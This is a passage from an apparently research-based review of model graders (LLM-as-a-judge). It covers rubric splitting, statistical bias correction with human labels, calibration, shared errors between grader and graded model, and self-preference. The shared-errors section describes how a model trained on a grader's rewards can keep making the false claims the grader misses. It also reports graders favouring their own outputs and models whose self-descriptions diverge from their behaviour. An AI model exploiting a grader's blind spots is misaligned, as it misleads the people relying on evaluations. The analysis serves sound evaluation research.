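| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
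| DNA-ordering records | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

(The report's headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is a different comparison. It measures whole-rubric grading by these models against weaker models, not against splitting.)

The essays and harmful requests don't really test the common advice. Experts gave each essay one overall mark from 1 to 6, so a model had to generate the separate criteria, and a program tuned their weights on artificial examples. For the harmful requests, three people each decided whether the AI had complied, and the score was the number who thought it had, so it was at one end of the scale whenever all three agreed. A weighted average of several subcriteria will often land somewhere in the middle, which could account for much of the extra error.

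The biology answers are a fairer test, since experts had listed between 1 and 22 items that each answer should contain. Checking items one at a time reduced the error for all three smaller models and increased it slightly for the two larger ones, but for most of the models the difference was small enough to be chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble tracking many items at once, which is plausible and fits the coding graders' results.

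The DNA-ordering records are harder to reconcile with RuVerBench. They too can run to tens of thousands of tokens, yet all five models did better with the whole rubric. One difference is that the two studies count errors differently. If an agent completes four of six steps, and the grader misses one of those four but credits a step the agent didn't complete, the total is still four. Dev and colleagues would record no error, while Peng and colleagues would record two. A grader that reads everything together could therefore give accurate totals despite poor individual verdicts. The DNA-ordering study was also small, with 70 records, and used older models without step-by-step reasoning.

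Grading the whole rubric in one request is a sensible default if experts gave a single overall mark and only that mark matters. Separate requests are safer if the developer needs to know which criteria an answer failed and the grader has to search a long record. They are also expensive, because marking a 7,100-token report against 26 criteria separately means processing it 26 times, or about 185,000 tokens, although providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. For research reports, grading two to four criteria per request would cut most of that cost, and a developer can first check the loss in accuracy on a few hundred labelled criteria.

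## How can human labels correct a model grader's scores?

A model grader can get many criteria wrong and still give a useful average score if someone has measured its mistakes. The grader marks every criterion, and experts label a random sample of them. The developer uses the sample to estimate how far the grader's mistakes have shifted the average score, and corrects for that shift. The corrected score is an estimate of what the experts would have given, so any faults in their labels affect it too.

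The sample has to be random because experts who check only suspicious verdicts will make the grader look worse than it is. They also shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, because seeing them biases experts towards agreeing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, reports that its labelling form displayed the grader's verdict.

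### Removing two kinds of error

The correction needs two numbers from the labelled sample. The true-positive rate, $t$, is the share of met criteria that the grader marks as met. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of unmet criteria that it also marks as met. If the true share of met criteria is $\theta$, the grader will report

$$p = \theta t + (1-\theta) f$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

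$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model graders.

Suppose a grader marks 70% of criteria as met, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. The corrected score is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 66.7%. To check this, imagine that the answers meet 667 of 1,000 criteria. The grader passes 633 of those and wrongly passes 67 of the other 333, for a total of 700, or 70%.

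This grader scores weak models too high and very good ones slightly too low. A model that truly meets 90% of criteria would score 87.5%, because the few unmet criteria the grader passes by mistake don't offset the met criteria it wrongly fails.

Now suppose the grader is more lenient towards a second model, perhaps because that model writes more confidently, and passes 35% of the criteria that model's answers fail to meet. If the second model also has a raw score of 70%, its corrected score is (0.70 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35), or 58.3%. The two models have the same raw score, but their corrected scores differ by more than eight points. Applying the first model's error rates to both would hide this difference, because both would get a corrected score of 66.7%.

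Error rates do vary like this in practice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. One answer always came from Claude Opus 4. The gap between the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates was 0.43 when the other answer came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.14 when it came from Qwen3-235B. (Each figure comes from about 50 labels, so part of the difference may be chance.)

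*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading shared error rates can be. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with an answer key, so their true scores were known. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large did the grading, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
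|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and correcting them with shared error rates put it even further behind. The grader barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true-positive rate on Gemma's answers was only 9 points higher than its false-positive rate, versus 38 points for Qwen. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in the error rates. With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval was too wide to be useful.

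Sharing error rates between models can mislead even when the grader's accuracy doesn't differ significantly between them. This happened in maths, where the shared correction produced a confident lead for Qwen although the two models were practically tied.

### Why a significance test doesn't help

Many researchers report that their grader agrees well with people and then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. These tests account for chance variation in the verdicts but not for bias. If two models each truly meet 60% of criteria, and the grader has the same false-positive rates as before, 20% for one and 35% for the other, their raw scores will be about 65% and 71%. With 2,000 verdicts for each model, this spurious difference would be highly significant on a standard test, and collecting more verdicts would make it look more certain.

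In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises researchers never to do this. In simulations with numerical scores, false findings were most likely when the grader's agreement with people was "almost perfect" by many of the usual measures. One plausible reason is that even a small consistent bias stands out when a grader has little random error.

### What a small labelled sample does to the result

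Suppose experts label 60 criteria and mark 40 as met and 20 as not met. The grader passes 38 of the 40 and 4 of the 20, which gives the rates of 95% and 20% from the example. But 20 criteria are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%, and over that range the corrected score falls from 71% to 53%.

The variance of the corrected score combines the uncertainty from all three estimated rates:

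$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts behind the raw score, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled criteria that the experts marked not met and met. Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. With 2,000 verdicts and the 60 labels, the margin of error is about 10 points. A developer who ignored the correction would report 70%, plus or minus 2 points, and that range doesn't include the true score.

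(These margins treat all verdicts as independent. Several criteria usually apply to the same answer, so the real margins are wider. Rao and Callison-Burch chose not to put an ordinary confidence interval on their chemistry result for this reason.)

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the width of the 95% interval below 10 points. This example is unusually favourable because the observed rate and the false-positive rate are both 30%, so the corrected score is 0 and the interval can't extend below 0. If the observed rate were 50%, the same formula and number of labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

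With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible values, such as a negative score when the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the observed rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the error rates for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the score and the error rates together, subject to constraints.

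### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures the grader's bias directly. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the grader's average over many unlabelled items and adds the average difference between the human labels and the grader's verdicts on the labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - v_j)$$

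In this formula, $v$ is a grader's verdict, $h$ is a human label, $N$ is the number of unlabelled items and $n$ is the number of labelled items. In the example, the grader passed 42 of the 60 labelled criteria and the experts passed 40, so the grader's pass rate was 3.3 percentage points too high. Subtracting that difference from the raw score of 70% gives 66.7%, as before. The two methods can differ when the full set doesn't resemble the sample. If the raw score had been 76%, this method would have given 72.7% and the error-rate correction 74.7%.

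The formula requires only a human score and a grader's score for the same item, so it also works for whole answers marked with weights and partial credit. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is poor, the factor shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone.

The table applies each method to the example, with 2,000 unlabelled verdicts. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

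| Method | 60 human labels | 200 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, no grader | ±11.9 | ±6.5 |
| Error-rate correction | ±10.2 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.2 | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±7.7 | ±4.4 |

The grader in this example judges 90% of criteria correctly, but the error-rate correction is barely more precise than ignoring the grader. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than error-rate correction in large samples whenever the grader is imperfect. They also prove that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts.

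They also tried the methods on their chatbot comparisons, using 10% of the human preferences as labels. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with error-rate correction. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human labels in each sample would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide on their own, so the graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added nothing. Lee and colleagues found a similar result for error-rate correction on older chatbot comparisons. None of the seven graders they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

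People's preferences between chatbots are hard to predict, which limits how much any correction can gain from a grader's scores. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. To address this, the paper trains a classifier to identify the comparisons on which the grader is likely to agree with people.

One advantage of error-rate correction is that the labelled sample can contain a different share of met criteria from the full set. Suppose the experts labelled harder material, on which answers met only half the criteria. With the same error rates, the grader would score this sample 7.5 points too high, so prediction-powered inference would lower the 70% to 62.5%. Error-rate correction would still give 66.7%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same trade-off in an experiment. Its method, which learns to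 convert grader scores into expected true scores, needed fewer labels, but error-rate correction handled changes in the mix of good and bad answers better.

That advantage disappears if the error rates themselves change, as they did between Gemma and Qwen. Collecting new labels for each model is safer. With separate labels for the two models, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead in maths at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value of +0.3. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8, just below that interval. Because the grader was so weak, the estimate depended mostly on the labelled samples, which may have favoured Gemma by chance.

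Arawjo has built these corrections into a free tool, evalstats, which refuses to report a result from fewer than 15 human labels.

### A limit on how many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

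The theorem assumes that verdicts are either right or wrong, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased, meaning right on average, and uses only the labels and the grader's verdicts. It also requires the grader to be right at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is. For a rubric, that upper limit is the share of criteria the graded model truly meets.

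Under the first set of assumptions, the best possible saving depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, each human label can do the work of at most

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. Dorner and colleagues show that when the grader is no more accurate than the model, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so $\tau$ can't exceed 2.

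For example, if a model meets 900 of 1,000 criteria and the grader is right 90% of the time, there are 100 real failures and 100 grading mistakes. A grader that passed everything would make 100 mistakes and provide no information. The most useful grader with 100 mistakes would catch every failure and raise 100 false alarms. Its "met" verdicts would always be right, but half of its 200 "not met" verdicts would be wrong, and only people could tell which ones.

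The number of labels needed is proportional to the remaining variance. Without the grader, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With it, only the 20% of verdicts that are doubtful contribute, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average across all verdicts is 0.05. The experts therefore need 56% as many labels as they would without the grader. If the model and the grader improve at the same rate, this share approaches half but never reaches it, because there are always as many false alarms as real failures.

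In experiments on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MT-Bench (a set of chatbot comparisons), the possible gain was usually below 2, even when the grader was somewhat better than the graded model. The exception was when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU.

The limit rises when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference becomes $2/\varepsilon$, so a grader that makes half as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to four. This matters for rubrics because checking whether a report names four causes is much easier than finding them. A rubric can also be so demanding that even an excellent model meets less than half of its criteria, while the grader still judges most of them correctly.

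The figures in earlier sections give an idea of the range. The values in the table hold if the number of grader verdicts is unlimited and, for the two RuVerBench rows, if the grader recognises met and unmet criteria equally well.

| Grader and material | $\rho^2$ | What each human label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A second physician on HealthBench | 0.13 | 1.15 labels |
| GPT-5.4 on RuVerBench's coding records | 0.48 | 1.9 labels |
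| Gemini 3.1 Pro on RuVerBench's research reports | 0.79 | 4.8 labels |

A model that graded HealthBench as well as another physician would save hardly any human labels, but the best grader of research reports could replace almost four in five. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and is too poor below 0.2. By the formula, each human label combined with the grader's scores is as useful as about 1.7 labels alone at the upper threshold and 1.25 at the lower.

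A developer could also avoid the limit by reusing error rates from an earlier model. This requires no new labels but risks a reversal like the one in biology. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to human graders. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels can't replace many expert labels either.

### Correcting an average doesn't repair the verdicts

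In the first example, the correction shows that the true score is 66.7%, but not which 67 of the 700 "met" verdicts are wrong. Mistakes can also cancel out in an average. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points despite 24 wrong verdicts. An accurate average is good enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular answer is safe, or a developer who uses each score as a training reward.

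Calibrating single verdicts is a different task, and the simplest method is to replace each verdict with the probability that an expert would mark the criterion as met. In the example, this is 90% after a "met" verdict and 11% after a "not met" one. This shows the grader's uncertainty, but every "met" verdict gets the same 90%, including the wrong ones. To do better, a method needs more information about each answer.

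Rulers, a method from Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, collects that information in three stages:

1. A model turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. The checklist then stays fixed for every text.
2. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where possible.
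3. A statistical model learns from 200 human-scored texts how to combine these marks into one score. It then matches the scores to the human scale by rank, so that a text at the 80th percentile of the model's scores gets the human score at the 80th percentile.

The last stage corrects problems such as a grader giving nearly everything a 4 while people use the whole scale. The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini, an older model, agrees with human scores, measured by weighted kappa.

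| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Short texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The middle column is the important comparison because it shows the ordinary grader calibrated with the same 200 human scores. On both sets of essays, calibration accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The rest must come from the checklist and from combining several marks instead of using one. On summaries, Rulers' remaining advantage is within the margin of error, and with only 100 human scores, the calibrated direct score did better than Rulers.

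Calibration can also make individual scores worse. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), calibration slightly improved graders' rankings of answers for faithfulness to their sources, but slightly worsened their rankings of summaries for completeness. On one set of summaries, it changed many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's fives to fours, and the rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The five marked examples that Rao and Callison-Burch gave their chemistry grader corrected 54 of its 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong.

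A calibration learned from one kind of text may not work for another. Hong and colleagues expect to need a new checklist and new human scores for each task. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which calibrates a grader separately for different groups of answers, warns that the method may not work for groups missing from the labelled data. Answers from a newly released model could easily be such a group.

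## Does a grader share the mistakes of the model it grades?

A grader without sources is unlikely to reject a false claim that it would have made itself. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 false claims. A grader that misses 10% of them at random leaves 10 undetected. A grader that accepts 60 of them because it would have made the same mistakes, and also misses 10% of the other 40, leaves 64 undetected.

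Testing this grader on a different model's answers might not reveal the problem. If the grader shares few of that model's false beliefs, it could still catch about 90% of the errors. This is one reason error rates measured on one model may not apply to another.

The damage is greater when a developer uses the scores as training rewards. The model loses points for the 36 false claims that the grader catches, so it learns to stop making them, but it keeps earning points for the other 64. By the end of training, the grader may find no errors in answers that still contain the kinds of false claims it misses.

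Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than independent mistakes would coincide.

### How two models come to hold the same false belief

Language models first learn to predict text, much of which comes from the same web pages. Models tend to repeat misconceptions that are common on those pages, as *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) notes. The true version may also be rare or worded inconsistently across pages. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that this can make a false statement more probable than the true one. Two models trained on those pages will probably pick up the same falsehood.

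Models should disagree more often when they are guessing. Two models that don't know the minute of Ohtani's birth will probably make up different minutes. If one grades the other, it doesn't share the false belief, but it may still accept the claim because it has no better answer.

Developers also often use an existing model to write or label training examples for a new one, which can pass on the existing model's mistakes. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) cites an earlier study in which graders favoured models trained on text the graders had generated.

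Some models share even more mistakes because they started as the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model that can read images with the text-only model it probably came from. When both were wrong on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Finally, developers adjust their models using people's ratings of answers. If raters at different companies all like a confident tone, the models will all learn to sound confident. Common tests may have the same effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of these tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

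There is little direct evidence on whether shared feedback leads models to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But that training often uses other models' outputs as well as human ratings, so the finding can't show which one strengthens the trend.

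### Familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths

Shared training text can also affect which claims a grader checks. American pages about ambulance bills are common on the English-language web, so a grader may accept the false claim that calling an ambulance in Japan costs money and doubt the true claim that it is free. A grader that searches only when it is uncertain would then look up the true claim but not the false one.

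Sending uncertain verdicts to a person would fail in the same way, because the person would see the true claim but not the false one.

A model with no evidence to check a claim against may have little to go on except how familiar the claim is. Familiarity doesn't make a claim any more or less verifiable, but the model can treat a claim that appears often in its training text as settled, and one that never appears there as unsupported or invented. The grader that flagged real medical studies as fabrications, especially recent ones, may have made the second mistake.

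Supplying a source helps a great deal but may not remove the problem entirely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2023 study of models deciding whether one statement followed from another. The models sometimes based their answer on whether the conclusion was familiar from their training text, rather than on the statement they had been given.

### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

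Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models, mostly using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
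| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The random baseline is too low, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the others attract 15% each. Two models that share nothing but the question would then agree 53.5% of the time when both are wrong (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Some of the agreement on Helm must come from such options. The harm to grading is the same whatever the cause, because the grader may make the same error as the model.

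Models with shared origins are more likely to make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after allowing for other differences, pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. Accuracy had a larger effect than a shared developer on Helm, where Kim and colleagues' figures imply that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added 2.2 points.

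So choosing a grader from another company may not help much if both models are very accurate. Mistakes in the answer key can exaggerate this trend, though. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions make up at most 6% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but they could make up 30% for a model that scores 90%. When two accurate models both answer such a question correctly, they are counted as sharing an error.

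### When the grader's own answer is the standard

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key to see how shared errors affect scores. Models less accurate than this grader scored too high, especially if they came from the same company as the grader, while more accurate models scored too low.

An invented example with 100 questions shows why. The grader answers 80 correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly. Both models are wrong on the other 20 questions and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them, matching the 60% rate from Helm. The grader marks those 12 as correct, so the weaker model scores 72%, although only 60% of its answers are right.

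Now suppose a stronger model answers 90 questions correctly, including all 80 that the grader got right. The grader marks the model's other 10 correct answers as wrong. Both get the last 10 questions wrong, but they give the same wrong answer to 6 of them, so the grader marks those 6 as correct. The stronger model scores 86% instead of 90%, and its lead over the weaker one shrinks from 30 points to 14.

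This is an extreme form of grading because the grader never reads the answer it marks. A grader that does read the answer might recognise a good explanation even if it would have answered differently.

Goel and colleagues ran an experiment closer to ordinary grading. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that make sense without answer options, and had models answer each one as multiple choice and in free text. Nine graders then marked the free-text answers correct or wrong from their own knowledge, with no reference answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each grader was to each model it graded.

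Their similarity measure works like Cohen's kappa. It defines chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would choose the same option. On questions with ten options, two independent models that are each right 60% of the time would agree on 37.8% of questions. If two real models with those accuracies agree on 55%, their similarity is 0.28. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing, so similarity is higher when models make the same mistakes.

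All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of the higher scores are deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate graders. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across graders. It was still statistically significant for all nine, and generally weaker for the larger graders.

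In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the grader ranked the two in the wrong order and gave both scores that were far too high.

Goel and colleagues point out that these are correlations. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to its grader without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that. The graders might also give higher scores to a familiar style of explanation, not only a familiar answer. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different now.

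Besides factual errors, graders may share a model's mistakes about its own behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. Other models' ratings tended to match these self-descriptions, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. A researcher who checked the self-descriptions only against model graders' ratings could wrongly conclude that the descriptions were accurate.

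The same problem affects OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3, in which o3 checked the answers of both. o3 was probably most likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which would make GPT-5's lead look smaller than it was. o3's web searches should have reduced this effect. The bias could instead favor GPT-5 if graders like o3 had supplied rewards during its training, because GPT-5's remaining errors would then tend to be ones that o3 can't detect.

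### Does a grader favour its own answers?

Model graders often give higher scores to their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. This is unfair only if the answers don't deserve the scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the difference between a grader's scores for its own answers and separate "gold" judgments of those answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a simpler comparison can mislead. Graders from four families of open models made 9,312 judgments about which of two answers was better. No grader judged its own answers, only those of a smaller or larger model from the same family. The table shows the average share of credit each family's answers received, with a tie counting as half.

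| Family of the answer | From the grader in the same family | From the other three graders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The Llama difference is 3.4 points before rounding.)

Comparing different graders' verdicts on the same family's answers shows that Qwen and Yi were equally biased toward their own families. If we compared only how each grader treated its own family and other families, Qwen would seem strongly biased and Yi unbiased, because all the graders judged Qwen's answers favorably and the other graders judged Yi's least favorably.

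These graders were weak, picking a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped. The researchers counted those cases as ties. The family effect remained after several controls for quality, including human judgments of some of the pairs, although the people often disagreed.

Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to the grader, word for word, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the statistical effect of family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less closely related to predictability than to the length of the answer and the grader's ability to recognise its own work.

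Clear criteria don't necessarily prevent self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models as graders on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer follows the instruction "no commas" (IFEval) or whether a program passes a particular test (LiveCodeBench). They also used HealthBench, where they compared the graders' decisions with a majority vote of five models.

For each grader, they calculated how often it wrongly passed criteria that its own answers had failed, and divided that by the same rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

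| Grader | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

Only two of the 12 graders had a significant preference on IFEval, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them. Its ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is much harder to dismiss, especially because 97% of its verdicts there were correct.

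Favouritism could explain the high ratio, but so could GPT-5 repeating its own mistakes. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it may write a faulty program and then miss the fault when checking it, because of the same misunderstanding. Many of the other models' failures are on problems that GPT-5 understands, so it can easily spot those. This would make the ratio high even if GPT-5 couldn't tell which model wrote each program.

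Pombal and colleagues partly tested this by comparing programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups and was zero in the easiest group. But they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all 12 graders, which doesn't identify the problems that GPT-5 in particular misunderstood.

### Favouritism and shared mistakes

A better control is to check how the grader treats other models' wrong answers to questions it also got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* with 37,448 pairs of answers, repeating the designs of four earlier studies. In each case, the grader had to choose between its own answer and a better one. The researchers then replaced the grader's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative.

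On MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 62% of being the better one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Roughly 19 points therefore seem to be real self-preference. For Llama-3.1-8B, both figures were about 35%, which suggests no self-preference. Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

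This result doesn't show that graders are reliable. Qwen still assigned a 62% probability to a wrong answer being better than a right one, and most of that was unrelated to which model wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues attribute that part to general uncertainty on hard questions, but shared mistakes would produce the same pattern, because a grader that makes a mistake will accept the same wrong answer from any model. The results were also similar when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the grader.

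Hiding who wrote an answer can prevent favouritism that depends on knowing the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no right answer and found that self-preference disappeared when graders didn't know who wrote each response. Labelling a response as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the labels were false. But hiding authorship won't help a grader that misunderstands the question. Such a grader needs the relevant source or a correct answer to compare with.

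On HealthBench, it is harder to tell whether a model deserves the higher scores it gives itself. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than the panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. That difference could change the order of leading models. But GPT-5 wasn't on the panel, and it may sometimes have been right when the panel was wrong. Comparing its verdicts with physicians' would be a better test. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that describe faults, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than on criteria about following instructions.

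### When two graders make the same mistake

Two graders can make the same mistakes as each other without sharing those of the model that wrote the answer. For example, both could misread a criterion about tone even if neither shares any of that model's factual errors. Shared mistakes between graders mainly make a second grader less useful as a check on the first.

Shared mistakes among graders can be very common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on the same 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

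Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for mistakes shared by two types of grader. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are language models that reason before giving a verdict. TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict, without an explanation. All five graded the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, mostly in September 2026. The pairs formed nine panels, sampled from seven benchmarks with human labels.

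Seven panels mostly used scales with several levels, for material such as learners' essays and chatbot dialogue. From each panel, the researchers took each classifier's 12 most confident wrong verdicts. That gave 84 errors per classifier and 252 language-model verdicts on them.

| Classifier | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
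| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because, if graders are all stricter than people, they will often give the same low mark without making the same specific mistake. To account for this, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that wrong mark to other answers with the same criterion and human label. The models repeated the errors far more often than this baseline predicted. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors, 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for Decider.

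A grader's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether another grader would correct its errors. But these are the most extreme errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch counted all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, between 18.8 and 34.2 percentage points on six of the seven panels and 8.6 points on the panel of learners' essays.

Some of the "errors" may also be faults in the human labels. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from panels with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. If a label is wrong or close to arbitrary, several good graders can all disagree with it for the same good reason.

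Rao and Callison-Burch suggest other explanations too. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, while the graders read the criteria literally. On the learners' essays, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while Jev and the three language models did so in at most 4.2%. This gap could arise if the raters compared learners with one another and the graders applied the description of excellent English literally. Graders may also be reluctant to give top marks in general.

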